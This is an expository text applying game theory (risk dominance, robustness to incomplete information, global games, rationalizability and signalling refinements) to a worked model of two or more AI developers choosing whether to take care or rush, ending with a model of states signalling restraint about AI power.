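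An action is risk-dominant in the two-developer game if it is best against a rival equally likely to take either action. Under John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general definition, from 1988, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from switching alone. At θ = 5, each developer loses 0.5 by switching alone from mutual care and 0.75 by switching alone from mutual rushing, so the products are 0.25 and 0.5625 and Rush is risk-dominant. At θ = 6, the products are 1 and 0.25, and Careful is risk-dominant. The risk-dominant action changes from Rush to Careful at θ = 16/3.

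If the developers have different safety values, mutual care is risk-dominant when the minimum probabilities they must assign to each other taking care add up to less than 1. A developer with θ = 5 needs a probability of 0.6, and a rival known to have θ = 6 needs 0.33. These add up to 0.93, so the more concerned rival can make care risk-dominant for the pair.

### Requiring survival in every nearby game

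Kajii and Morris (1995), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, turned the email game from a single example into a general test. They call a Bayesian game an ε-elaboration of the original game if it has the same players and actions and if, with probability 1 − ε, each player has the original payoffs and knows it. In the remaining cases, the payoffs may be completely different, and the players' private information may take any form. An equilibrium is robust if, once ε is small enough, every ε-elaboration has an equilibrium in which the players choose each combination of actions with nearly the same probability as in the original equilibrium. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine had required only that some sequence of nearby games support an outcome.

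The email game at θ = 5 is a 1 per cent elaboration, and reducing both the chance that θ = 3 and the chance of losing a message gives elaborations with arbitrarily small ε. Both developers always rush in all of them, so mutual care is not robust. Oyama (2023) points out in *Robustness to Incomplete Information* that the same construction shows that, in general, risk-dominated equilibria are not robust.

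Kajii and Morris give two conditions that guarantee robustness. One uses correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium in which each player privately receives its part of a randomly drawn combination of actions and none gains by deviating alone. In any elaboration with a small ε, the players' average behaviour is approximately a correlated equilibrium of the original game, because their private information can serve the same role as these recommendations. If the original game has only one correlated equilibrium, average behaviour must therefore stay close to it. This condition establishes robustness in the two-developer game when θ is below 4 or above 8, where one action is dominant, but not when θ is between those values.

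The other condition covers that range. An equilibrium is robust if it is p-dominant and the players' values of p add up to less than 1. The proof uses the fact that, under this condition on the sum, an event that is almost certain to occur is also almost certain to be common p-belief, however the players' information is arranged. If the sum is 1 or more, an event can be almost certain and still never be common p-belief.

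The theorem also gives a rate. If both developers need a belief of p, some equilibrium has mutual care with probability at least 1 − κε, where κ = (1 − p)/(1 − 2p). In the two-developer game κ is (2θ − 8)/(3θ − 16), which gives these guarantees:

| θ | κ | Mutual care if ε is 1% | Mutual care if ε is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 14 | At least 86% | No guarantee |
| 5.5 | 6 | At least 94% | At least 40% |
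| 6 | 2 | At least 98% | At least 80% |
| 7 | 1.2 | At least 98.8% | At least 88% |

Mutual care at θ = 5.4 is formally robust, but a 10 per cent chance of different payoffs removes the guarantee. An analyst who thinks doubts of that size are realistic should report κ as well as whether the equilibrium is robust.

Apart from ties, every game with two players and two actions each has exactly one robust equilibrium. If there are two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one is robust. In the two-developer game, the robust equilibrium is mutual rushing below 16/3 and mutual care above it. At exactly 16/3, no equilibrium is robust.

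### How much depends on the kind of doubt

With more players, even a unique and strict equilibrium can fail to be robust. In an example from Kajii and Morris, three players can each choose Safe for a sure payoff of 1/4, or choose Heads or Tails and try to differ from one particular opponent. A player that chooses Heads or Tails gets 1 for differing, loses 1 for matching, and gets 0 if the opponent chose Safe. The opponents form a circle. All three choosing Safe is the only equilibrium, and any player would lose 1/4 by switching alone. But suppose that, with a small probability, one player has a dominant reason to choose Heads, and the players learn about it in overlapping stages, as in the email game. A player who thinks its opponent is at least two-thirds likely to choose Heads prefers Tails, the next player answers with Heads, and so on round the circle, so nobody ever chooses Safe. Each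 preference in this chain is strict, so slightly different payoffs would not stop it. Games with no robust equilibrium are therefore not limited to rare cases of tied payoffs.

These failures occur only when the doubts have a particular structure. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium survives if the players' private information is independent, or if the number of possible states has a fixed limit and ε is small enough. Independence blocks the contagion because a developer then learns nothing about its rival's information from its own. They warn against relying too much on a fixed limit, since doubts of roughly one over the number of states produce essentially the same failures. In the capped email exchange with a 1 per cent loss rate, for example, a limit of ten messages does little harm, but a limit of a hundred makes mutual care unlikely.

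Mutual care survives partly because the developers are assumed to have a common prior, the shared distribution of types in Harsanyi's main case. The link between probability and common p-belief requires this assumption, and in the email game it keeps each developer's probability that its rival is one message behind close to a half. Kajii and Morris give an example without a common prior, which can be adapted to two developers with θ = 7. Both initially think it 99 per cent likely that A has θ = 7 and 1 per cent likely that it has θ = 3. Each then receives private evidence and concludes from it that the other is probably one step closer to the case where A is reckless. A developer with θ = 7 rushes if it is more than 6/7 sure that its rival will rush. If each is more than 6/7 sure of its own conclusion, rushing spreads through every step, even though mutual care at θ = 7 is robust under a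 common prior.

### Potential functions

With more than two developers, the test based on adding up the required beliefs is much harder to pass. The sum must still be less than 1, so each of four identical developers would have to be willing to take care when it assigns some probability below 1/4 to all the others doing so. Potential functions often give a sharper answer. A potential function assigns one number to each combination of actions. When one player alone switches actions, that number changes by exactly as much as the player's payoff.

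In the two-developer game, we set the potential of mutual rushing to 0. If one developer switches from rushing to care, its payoff changes by θ/4 − 2, so that is the potential when one developer is careful. If the other then switches too, its payoff changes by θ/2 − 2, so the potential of mutual care is 3θ/4 − 4.

| Outcome | Potential | At θ = 5 | At θ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rush | 0 | 0 | 0 |
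| One careful, one rushing | θ/4 − 2 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Both careful | 3θ/4 − 4 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

If a single outcome has the highest potential, it is robust. In *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Morris and Ui (2026) credit this result to Ui (2001), who used a slightly weaker notion of robustness, and to later work by Pram. In the two-developer game, mutual rushing has the highest potential when θ is below 16/3, and mutual care does when θ is above it. Risk dominance selects the same outcomes.

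A numerical example shows the idea of the proof. Take any elaboration of the game at θ = 6 in which both developers have their ordinary payoffs with probability 1 − ε, and let the ordinary types choose the joint plan that maximises expected potential, given what the unusual types do. No ordinary type can gain by switching alone, because its gain would raise expected potential, which is already at its maximum. If the ordinary types all took care, expected potential would be at least 0.5(1 − ε) − 0.5ε, or 0.5 − ε, so the chosen plan must achieve at least that much. Mutual care has a potential of 0.5 and every other outcome has a potential of 0 or less, so mutual care must occur with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This matches the guarantee in the earlier table, where κ is 2 at θ = 6.

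With three developers, the potential test can confirm that universal care is robust at lower values of θ than the condition on beliefs can. Suppose rushing still earns 2 more in the market and each rushing developer still halves the chance of avoiding disaster. Taking care then changes a developer's payoff by θ/2 − 2 if both rivals are careful, θ/4 − 2 if one is, and θ/8 − 2 if neither is. Universal care has a potential of 7θ/8 − 6, which is positive when θ is above about 6.86, whereas the condition on beliefs requires θ to be above 8. With four developers the potential threshold rises to about 8.53, although universal care is a strict equilibrium above θ = 4 for any number of developers. On these assumptions, a careful equilibrium becomes easier to upset as the number of developers grows.

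Many games have no exact potential function. In 2005, Morris and Ui introduced generalised potential functions, which can rank sets of actions instead of single actions. A monotone potential is a special case that requires only inequalities between changes in payoff and changes in potential. Oyama and Takahashi proved in 2020 that monotone potentials almost completely determine which equilibria pass the test when each player has two actions and one player's care makes care more attractive to the others. As Morris and Ui report, if such a game has no monotone potential that favours universal care, then, apart from exceptional payoffs, some remote doubts leave rushing as the only action that survives repeated elimination of strictly dominated actions. Universal care at θ = 6 therefore fails the test with three developers, although it passes with two.

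### When the analyst's own model has private values

So far the test has started from a game in which the developers know each other's payoffs. In the cutoff calculation, each developer has private information because it knows only its own θ. Morris and Ui's 2026 paper extends robustness to such models. The analyst specifies the players' beliefs approximately, but does not know whether the players also receive correlated signals that are individually uninformative.

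Such signals can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether two players want to choose the same action or different ones, and neither sees the result. Each gets an expected payoff of 1/2 whatever they do. In a nearby game with overlapping information like that of the email game, repeated elimination of dominated actions leaves a single plan, under which the players almost always coordinate correctly and each gets nearly 1. Yet each player, given only their own information, still considers heads and tails almost equally likely. No ordinary equilibrium of the original game is robust.

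When a game has a potential function and one player's care encourages another's, a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is robust if it is the only one that maximises the potential's expected value. This result applies to the two-developer game with private values once we divide each developer's payoffs by its own θ, which does not affect its choices, and treat the range of θ as a long list of separate values. Each careful developer then adds 1/4 − 2/θ to the potential, and if both are careful, the potential rises by another 1/4.

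When θ lay between 4.5 and 5.5, the calculation gave three equilibria. Universal rushing is robust because it has the highest expected potential, at 0, compared with −0.05 for universal care and −0.07 for the middle equilibrium. If θ lies between 5.5 and 6.5 instead, universal care has the highest expected potential, at 0.08. For the range from 2 to 10, the calculation gave only one equilibrium, with a cutoff of 4.88, and it passes the test automatically. However, the test considers only games in which almost everybody's beliefs stay close to those in the model, so it does not protect an analyst who chose the wrong range of θ.

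### A robust careful equilibrium does not exclude a reckless one

Robustness requires every nearby game to have some equilibrium close to the one being tested, though the nearby game may have other equilibria that are not close. Mutual care at θ = 6 is robust, and the email game with θ = 6 has an equilibrium in which the developers almost always take care. It also has an equilibrium in which both rush regardless of which messages arrive, because each expects the other to do so.

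A different doubt would exclude it. Suppose A's unlikely alternative value is 9 instead of 3, and its computer starts the exchange only if its value is 6. If B receives nothing, it now thinks it 50.25 per cent likely that A has θ = 9 and is taking care. That is more than the one-third it needs, so B takes care. An A with θ = 6 that receives no confirmation takes care for the same reason, and care spreads through every stage. A forecast of care at θ = 6 therefore needs evidence about which remote possibility worries the developers, a reckless rival or a cautious one. (Global games obtain a single prediction by assuming a particular kind of private error.)

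Kajii and Morris accordingly say that they do not intend robustness as a new refinement. They also consider the objection, which they attribute to Rubinstein and others, that real players might ignore such fine points of belief and act as if payoffs were common knowledge. They reply that players with limited reasoning might sensibly follow a different rule. Under this rule, if the payoffs have been publicly announced, players choose the equilibrium that is best for everybody or otherwise stands out. If the payoffs have not been announced, players choose the action that is part of an equilibrium whatever the details, if there is one. Two developers following this rule at θ = 6 would take care with or without an announcement. At θ = 5 they would take care only after a public announcement, and private assurances would leave them both rushing.

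## Selecting an equilibrium with small private errors

At θ = 6, mutual care is robust to any sufficiently small doubt about the payoffs, but mutual rushing is still an equilibrium. To forecast one of them, an analyst needs a reason to exclude the other. Small errors in how players observe the payoffs can provide one. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a wide range and each player observes them with a small private error. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed that in games with two players and two actions, as the errors vanish, iterated elimination of dominated strategies forces the players to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

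### Removing actions from both ends

Suppose the two developers have the same θ but neither knows it exactly, perhaps because it depends on how much damage a disaster would do. θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 10. Each developer makes a private estimate of θ, with an error that is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1 and is independent of its rival's. To simplify the arithmetic, let each developer act as if its estimate were the true value. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) shows that this simplification makes almost no difference when errors are small.

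The analyst first checks that each action is dominant at some θ. The value of θ ranges from 2 to 10, and a developer always rushes when θ is below 4 and always takes care when θ is above 8.

A developer with an estimate of 4.1 would take care only if it were at least 95 per cent sure that its rival would. But the rival has a 12.5 per cent chance of having an estimate below 4, in which case it rushes. The probability that the rival takes care is therefore at most 87.5 per cent, so the developer rushes too. The same reasoning applies to every estimate up to about 4.13. Once the developers know this, it applies to estimates up to 4.24, then 4.33, and so on. Similar reasoning from the other end lowers the threshold above which developers take care from 8 to 7.84, then 7.70, then 7.56.

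The two boundaries keep moving until they meet. A developer whose estimate lies on a boundary thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be on either side, so it expects care with probability 1/2. The boundaries can stop only at the risk-dominance threshold, θ = 16/3, where that probability is just high enough to justify choosing Careful. Each developer therefore takes care if its estimate is above 16/3 and rushes if it is below. At θ = 5 both rush, although mutual care would give both a higher payoff, and at θ = 6 both take care. If the errors were ten times smaller, the removal would take more rounds but end at the same cutoff.

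The forecasts of rushing and of care depend on different remote regions of θ. If θ could lie only between 3 and 7, rushing would still spread up from 4 to 16/3, but care would not spread down because it would not be dominant for any developer. Universal rushing would then again be an equilibrium. The forecast of care at θ = 6 therefore requires some chance, however small, that θ is above 8.

That possibility becomes less plausible as the number of developers grows. Morris and Shin give a shortcut for games with many identical players and two actions, in which each player assumes that every possible share of the others taking a given action is equally likely, and chooses its best response. With three developers, each gives equal probability to zero, one and two careful rivals. If the payoffs extend to more developers as they did for the potential function, the thresholds are as follows.

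| Developers | Universal care is an equilibrium from | Private errors select care above | Care is dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.33 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.86 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 8.53 | 32 |
| 6 | 4 | 12.19 | 128 |

With six developers, the analyst can use this method to forecast care at θ = 13 only if the developers think a value above 128 is possible.

### Why a small error can matter more than a large difference

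When each developer's θ was an independent draw between 4.5 and 5.5, the game had three equilibria. Here, with private errors of at most 0.1, it has only one, because a developer can now infer something about its rival from its own information.

With independent draws from 2 to 10, a developer with θ = 5 takes care because its own θ gives it no information about its rival's, which may well be 9. In the global game, a developer with an estimate of 5 can't expect its rival to have such a high θ, because it knows that its rival's estimate is also close to 5. Developers with slightly lower estimates rush because those with estimates slightly below theirs do, and it knows that its rival is probably one of these developers.

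The doubt about payoffs can be tiny. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, and both developers estimate θ at 5. By Morris and Shin's formula, each is 99 per cent sure that θ is above 4, 99 per cent sure that the other is 99 per cent sure of this, and so on through 30 levels. As in the email game, this confidence fails at some higher level, and both developers rush, although mutual care would be an equilibrium if it were common knowledge that θ was above 4.

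### What a public report changes

So far the developers have had only private information, apart from the very wide range in which θ lies. Suppose they also read a public report that estimates θ as y, with a standard error of τ. Each still has a private estimate with a standard error of σ. Morris and Shin study this arrangement in an investment game in which investing pays 1 more if the other player also invests. They find that a single equilibrium exists for every possible y only if

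σ²/τ⁴ × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

When τ is small, the left side is large and there can again be several equilibria. The same derivation for the two-developer game gives a limit of about 0.37 instead of 2π, because θ affects the payoffs differently.

The public report can have this effect even when it is less accurate than the private estimates. Several equilibria become possible once τ falls below about 0.34 if σ is 0.1, or below about 0.11 if σ is 0.01. In the second case, a report at the threshold is roughly ten times less accurate than each developer's private estimate.

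When the report is less accurate, there is only one equilibrium, but the report can still determine what happens. Suppose σ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. If the report puts θ at 5, a developer takes care when its overall estimate, which combines the report with its private information, is above about 5.6. If the report puts θ at 6, the cutoff falls to about 4.9. A developer with an overall estimate of 5.3 therefore rushes after the first report and takes care after the second, even though it considers the danger equally serious in both cases. It takes care after the second because it expects its rival's overall estimate to be a little higher than its own.

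Now let τ be 0.2, which is accurate enough to restore several equilibria. If the report gives θ as 5, there are equilibria with cutoffs of about 4.09, 4.74 and just under 8. In the first, both developers almost certainly take care, and in the last they almost certainly rush. Equilibria of both kinds also exist if the report gives θ as 6.

Whether publishing helps therefore depends on whether θ is below or above 16/3. With only private estimates, developers rush at θ = 5, so an accurate public report makes care possible again. At θ = 6 they already take care, and the report makes rushing possible again. A shared evaluation, in which both developers see the same test results and each knows that the other sees them, would have the same effect. Better private tests would instead push both developers towards using the cutoff of 16/3.

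The International AI Safety Report is public in the required sense, since every developer can read it and knows that its rivals can too. But developers can learn from a report on danger only about what they have in common. Each developer still has private information about how much it would give up to avoid a disaster.

Advertising offers some evidence that publicity matters. Morris and Shin describe a study by Michael Chwe of the Super Bowl, where advertisers pay more per viewer than they do for smaller audiences. Chwe found that the premium came from sellers of products that people want more when others buy them too, such as computers that work best with other people's. The finding depends partly on his judgement about which products belong in that group.

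### When the selected equilibrium depends on the errors

With two players and two actions, the distribution of the errors does not affect the outcome in the limit as the errors vanish. Morris and Shin separate this result into two findings. The first is that vanishing errors leave only one outcome. This also holds for many games with more players and actions, provided that a higher action by one player encourages higher actions by the others and that the extreme actions are dominant at extreme values. The second is that the outcome is the same for every distribution of errors, which often fails in larger games.

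It holds for the identical developers in the table above, even if some of them measure θ much more accurately than others. It can fail when three players have different payoffs, or when two identical players have four actions each. In a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, the outcome depends on how well informed the large trader is relative to the small ones. The same could be true of a model with one dominant AI laboratory and several smaller ones, and the analyst would then need to know the relative accuracy of their private information as well as their payoffs.

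Even in the two-developer game, the method assumes that the developers have common knowledge of how the errors arise. Morris and Shin admit that this assumption is hard to defend literally, since the method was meant to avoid assuming common knowledge of θ. They value global games as a manageable way to generate realistic layers of beliefs about others' beliefs. On that reading, the cutoff of 16/3 applies under one plausible pattern of beliefs.

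### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A structure theorem for rationalizability with application to robust predictions of refinements*, show how strongly the selected equilibrium depends on the pattern of private errors. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated removal of actions that are never a best response. At θ = 5, Careful and Rush are both rationalizable because each is the best response to itself.

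Their theorem requires the possible payoffs to be rich enough that every action is dominant under some of them, as in a global game. For any type in a finite model and any action that is rationalizable for it, there is another type with nearly the same beliefs for which that action is the only rationalizable one, and it remains so after further small changes in beliefs. "Nearly the same" means that the two types' beliefs about payoffs, their beliefs about others' beliefs, and so on agree closely up to whatever level the analyst chooses.

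In the two-developer game, suppose A has θ = 5 and is certain that B also has θ = 5. But A is certain that B is certain that A has θ = 9. A therefore expects B to choose Careful, because B would expect A to do so, and A's only rationalizable action is Careful. If we replace the 9 with a 3, A's only rationalizable action is Rush. By adding more layers of "A thinks that B thinks", we can push the odd belief beyond any level that an analyst could examine. The proof by Weinstein and Yildiz generalises this idea by starting with remote types for which an action is dominant and working back towards the type of interest.

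The developers can share a common prior. In a variant of the email game, A has θ = 5 or θ = 9 with equal probability, and half of all messages get lost. A developer still waiting for a message thinks it two-thirds likely that its rival is one step closer to the case where A has θ = 9. Being careful is optimal if the rival is careful with probability at least 0.6, so care spreads from that case through every stage. If θ = 9 is replaced by θ = 3, rushing spreads instead. After a long exchange in either variant, both developers know that θ is 5, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, yet only care is rationalizable in the first variant and only rushing in the second.

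This is why no refinement gives a robust prediction of its own. Suppose an analyst predicts Careful at θ = 5 because mutual care gives both developers a higher payoff. In a neighbouring model where only Rush is rationalizable, the same refinement must select Rush. If the analyst cannot tell the two models apart, the original prediction is unreliable. A refinement that selects Rush because it is risk-dominant has the same problem, since only Careful is rationalizable in another neighbouring model.

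Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction is robust only if it holds for every rationalizable strategy, in which case the analyst did not need the refinement. When θ is common knowledge in the two-developer game, the robust predictions are Rush for θ below 4 and Careful for θ above 8, and there are none between those values.

The theorem also changes how to interpret a model with several possible outcomes. By this measure of closeness, any type with two rationalizable actions lies arbitrarily near types with only one, so a model that allows two outcomes is an idealisation of several more detailed situations, each with a single outcome. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that types with several rationalizable actions aren't thereby improbable, because closeness doesn't measure how common such types are.

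### Which beliefs count as nearby

One reply is that agreement through many levels of belief is a poor measure of closeness. *Topologies on types* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2006) proposes a strategic topology, in which two types are close if they behave similarly in every game. It compares types by how large a mistake a player would have to tolerate for an action to be rationalizable.

The original email game illustrates the measure at θ = 5, where A might have θ = 3 and 1 per cent of messages get lost. Under common knowledge of θ, Careful is rationalizable without any mistake. In the email game, a developer waiting for a message expects to lose 0.128 by taking care, even if every rival that has received more messages is careful. The tolerance needed is therefore 0.128 whether one message has arrived or a thousand. The email game never becomes strategically close to common knowledge,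 although the levels of shared knowledge grow without limit.

According to *Uniform topologies on types* (2010), an analyst who allows a larger set of changes in beliefs than the strategic topology does will make some prediction that is not robust. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) gives a similar result for equilibrium in whole models of who knows what. Two such models are close if, with high probability, the players have approximate common knowledge that their beliefs in the two models are close. An analyst who relies on this standard has to find out what is approximately common knowledge among the developers, not only what each one believes separately.

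A stricter standard of closeness, however, does not justify refinements. If the developers are strategically close to common knowledge that θ = 5, then care and rushing both remain equilibria, at least approximately. The standard keeps the set of two outcomes from changing suddenly but gives no reason to choose between them.

Another reply is that the analyst may know enough to exclude the odd types. Penta (2013) points out that the richness condition amounts to dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which is a stricter test than many settings require. If it is common knowledge that θ lies between 4.5 and 7.5, neither action is dominant for any player, so no chain of reasoning can start and both actions remain rationalizable.

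Partial knowledge is more useful for choosing between the two equilibria. Suppose the developers and the analyst all know that nobody has a θ above 8, but cannot rule out values below 4. Some nearby beliefs then make rushing the only rationalizable action at θ = 5 or θ = 6, but none make care the only rationalizable action there. Mutual rushing is an equilibrium under all of these beliefs, so a forecast of rushing would remain valid under any of them, unlike a forecast of care. The reverse would be true if the developers could rule out values below 4 but not those above 8.

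Such knowledge helps less when a game repeats. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz show that even when players are sure that the payoffs of the repeated game and the discount factor are common knowledge, small changes in beliefs can make any feasible payoff the only rationalizable one, as long as it gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. Wang's *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2026) gives exact conditions for a structure theorem to hold in games with successive moves.

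The analyst may also know where the developers' beliefs came from. Kajii and Morris's test allows only models in which the ordinary payoffs are almost certain before anyone receives private information. This restriction excludes the variant in which A is equally likely to have θ = 5 or θ = 9, and it is why mutual rushing at θ = 5 passes their test but fails Weinstein and Yildiz's.

Weinstein and Yildiz accept that such knowledge supports stronger predictions. Suppose an analyst assigns a probability of 80 per cent to θ = 5 being common knowledge and 10 per cent to each of two variants in which messages can be lost. The analyst then learns that the developers have at least 20 levels of shared knowledge. In either variant, the probability of a message exchange that long is less than one in a million, so the analyst can be almost sure that θ is common knowledge and apply a refinement to that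 game.

This reasoning requires knowing what process generated the players' beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz think that in most real cases of incomplete information there is no such process, and the players just start with beliefs about each other. Two laboratories that estimate a danger using tests of known accuracy might meet the requirement for their beliefs about that danger. But their beliefs about each other's motives don't come from a comparable process, so an analyst has no basis for dismissing unusual ones as improbable.

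## Reading signals of concern for safety

A developer that wants its rival to take care can try to change what the rival believes about it. Statements alone have little effect, because a developer benefits from a careful rival at every θ and so has reason to make the same claims whatever its θ. A costly act may have more effect if a developer with a low safety value would not find it worthwhile. Michael Spence made this argument about education in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A degree can convince employers that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, provided able workers find degrees easier to get.

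In a signalling game, a sender that knows its own type chooses an act, and a receiver that sees the act but not the type responds. Suppose developer B has θ = 6 and both developers know it. Developer A has θ = 6 with probability 20 per cent and θ = 3 with probability 80 per cent, and only A knows which. Before they play the two-developer game, A may pay k for a visible safeguard that does not otherwise change the payoffs. B sees whether A bought it, and then each developer chooses Careful or Rush.

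### Beliefs after an unexpected act

If neither type of A buys, B learns nothing from A's decision not to buy. An A with θ = 3 always rushes, so B expects A to take care with probability at most 0.2. B would need that probability to be at least 1/3 to take care itself, so it rushes, and both types of A then rush too. The low type earns 3.75 and the high type earns 4.5.

Whether silence by both types is an equilibrium depends on what B would do if A bought the safeguard. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, every player's plan is a best response at every point in the game, given its beliefs there, and those beliefs follow from the players' plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that a buyer has θ = 6 is the probability that A has θ = 6 and buys, divided by the total probability of a purchase. If no type ever buys, both numbers are zero and the ratio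 is undefined, so B may hold any belief about a buyer's type. If B believes that a buyer probably has θ = 3, it rushes after a purchase, so the safeguard gains A nothing and silence is an equilibrium at any positive price.

Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, adds a requirement on these beliefs. They must be the limit of what Bayes' rule would give if every action had a small probability of happening by mistake, as that probability shrinks to zero. The requirement excludes no beliefs here, because it allows either type to make more mistakes. If both types buy by mistake equally often, B still thinks a buyer is 20 per cent likely to have θ = 6. That likelihood approaches 1 if the high type makes far more mistakes and 0 if the low type does.

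### Asking who could gain

In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a way to restrict the receiver's beliefs after an unexpected act. Under their intuitive criterion, the receiver rules out any type that would do worse by the act than in equilibrium, even if the receiver responded as favourably as possible. The equilibrium fails the criterion if some remaining type would then be sure to gain from the act.

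To apply it, the analyst needs to know what B's care is worth to each type of A.

| A's safety value | Best payoff if B rushes | Best payoff if B takes care | Value of B's care |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 3 | 3.75 (by rushing) | 7.5 (by rushing) | 3.75 |
| θ = 6 | 4.5 (by rushing) | 10 (by taking care) | 5.5 |

At k = 4, a low type that bought the safeguard would end with at most 3.5, less than the 3.75 it gets by staying silent. A high type could end with 6 instead of 4.5. B should therefore conclude that a buyer has θ = 6.

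That is not quite enough, because two developers with θ = 6 may still both rush, but the price rules this out. A high type would rush after buying only if it expected care from B with probability below 1/3. It would then expect less than 6 from the game and less than 2 after paying, whereas staying silent would have given it 4.5. A sensible buyer therefore expects B to take care and does so itself, and B's best response is to take care too. If B responds to a purchase with care, the high type buys, so silence by both types is no longer an equilibrium. The same argument works at every k between 3.75 and 5.5. It leaves an equilibrium in which the high type buys, the low type does not, and B takes care only after a purchase.

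If the safeguard costs more than 5.5, neither type gains from buying it. Below 3.75, both types could gain, so the intuitive criterion rules out neither. A stronger test from the same paper, known as D1, compares the responses from B that would make buying worthwhile for each type. At k = 3, the low type gains from buying if B responds with care more than 80 per cent of the time, while the high type gains if B does so more than 58 per cent of the time. The high type therefore gains whenever the low type does, and also in some cases where the low type does not. Under D1, B must then attribute the purchase to the high type, which again rules out the equilibrium in which neither type buys.

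D1 requires a strong inference from B here. If B treated every purchase at k = 3 as proof of θ = 6, the low type would also buy, earning 4.5 instead of 3.75, and B's inference would be wrong. The game does have an equilibrium in which B is less trusting. All high types and half of the low types buy, and B takes care after 80 per cent of purchases. A cheap safeguard can thus convey some information without separating the types.

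### A rare type that wants publicity

These conclusions depend on which types the model includes. Suppose A has a 1 per cent chance of being a third type, which also has θ = 3 but values the publicity from the safeguard at more than k. This type buys the safeguard and then rushes. The probability of the ordinary low type is now 79 per cent.

Suppose the other two types stay silent. Purchases now have positive probability, so B infers by Bayes' rule that every buyer is after publicity and rushes after a purchase. At k = 4, a high type that bought the safeguard would get 0.5 instead of 4.5, so it stays silent. Bayes' rule determines every belief in this equilibrium, and the intuitive criterion cannot reject it because no act is unexpected. It remains an equilibrium even if the third type has a probability of one in a million. The deceptive type in the pause game, which announced pauses only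 to break them, protected a suspect equilibrium in the same way.

Dekel and Fudenberg's procedure shows this fragility even without the third type. Buying is strictly dominated for the low type at k = 4, and so is buying followed by rushing for the high type. B's plan to rush after a purchase is weakly but not strictly dominated, because it lowers B's payoff only if A buys. Rejecting silence therefore requires applying weak dominance in a second round, which the procedure does not allow.

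The safeguard can still signal concern for safety despite the rare type, because in another equilibrium the high type buys it too. A buyer then has θ = 6 with probability 20/21, or about 95 per cent, and B takes care. This equilibrium survives until publicity seekers are twice as common as high types. However, the analyst can no longer argue that the high type must signal, and so cannot infer from a developer's silence that its safety value is low.

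The argument holds again if the rare type is instead a developer who buys the safeguard out of conviction and always takes care. B then responds to a purchase by taking care, so the high type buys too, and silence is no longer an equilibrium. If both rare types exist, the other types can stay silent in equilibrium only if publicity seekers outnumber buyers with convictions by more than two to one. The forecast therefore depends on who would buy the safeguard for reasons unrelated to B.

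One defence of signalling refinements is that receivers learn from experience how to interpret unexpected signals. *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) models a population in which new players, who do not know how opponents behave, keep arriving, and players meet a random opponent each period. Patient senders try every signal they think might improve on their current best choice, so receivers see rare signals and learn who sends them. The paper also assumes that players know their opponents' payoff functions, which keeps senders from trying signals that no sensible response could reward. It compares the possible outcomes with divine equilibrium, a refinement close to D1 that Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel proposed in 1987. Divine equilibrium lies between two conditions based on learning, a looser one that every learning outcome satisfies and a stricter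 one that gives a lower bound on the set of outcomes learning can produce.

In the example at k = 4, new high types would experiment with the safeguard and low types would not. B would learn that those who buy the safeguard take care, as the intuitive criterion supposes. If publicity seekers outnumbered the experimenters by more than two to one, B would instead learn to ignore the safeguard. The theory thus gives a reason to trust the refinement where encounters are frequent and payoffs are known. But there are few leading AI developers, they have made pledges of this kind only once or twice, and the analyst is unsure of their payoffs.

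### Four kinds of cost

So far the signal has carried a sunk cost, which A bears whatever it does next. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) compares sunk costs with three other kinds of signalling cost. In its model, State A, based on the United States, is about to gain overwhelming power through AI. State B fears that A will use this power to threaten B's survival, and can start a preventive war. A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. It chooses a signal of size m, and B then decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

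War costs each side c. Exploitation is worth V to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and it costs B more than a war would. If A refrains, both sides get zero, apart from any cost of the signal. The four games differ only in when A pays m.

| Signal | Example | When A pays m | Can it stop an aggressive A from exploiting its power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that is embarrassing to break | Only if it exploits its power | Yes, if m is at least V |
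| Sunk cost | Mobilising troops | At once, whatever happens | No |
| Installment cost | Maintaining a foreign base | Later, whether or not it exploits its power | No |
| Reducible cost | Assets held in escrow | At once, but it recovers them if it refrains | Yes, if m is at least V |

With these payoffs, the restrained type is not the only type to send the signal in any of the four games. An aggressive A gains more from avoiding an early war because it gets to use its power afterwards, so it will make any sacrifice a restrained A would make to send the signal. Two of the signals still work because neither type wants to exploit its advantage after sending them, but they don't reveal A's type because both types send them.

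Patell and Guest find one exception, which arises when an aggressive A also suffers a loss r if it leaves its advantage unused, for instance because it fears that B will catch up. Tied hands and reducible costs can then separate the types if r is at least c and m is at least V + c, because the aggressive type would rather fight at once than break or keep its promise. Sunk and installment costs still cannot separate the types.

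Sunk costs are more likely to work as a signal in the two-developer game, because the high type gains more from being trusted than the low type does. The high type values B's care at 5.5 and the low type at 3.75, so a sunk cost between those values separates them. Whether a sunk cost is convincing therefore depends in part on which type gains more from being trusted. A laboratory that plans to use its rivals' restraint to take a decisive lead resembles Patell and Guest's aggressive state more than the low type with θ = 3.

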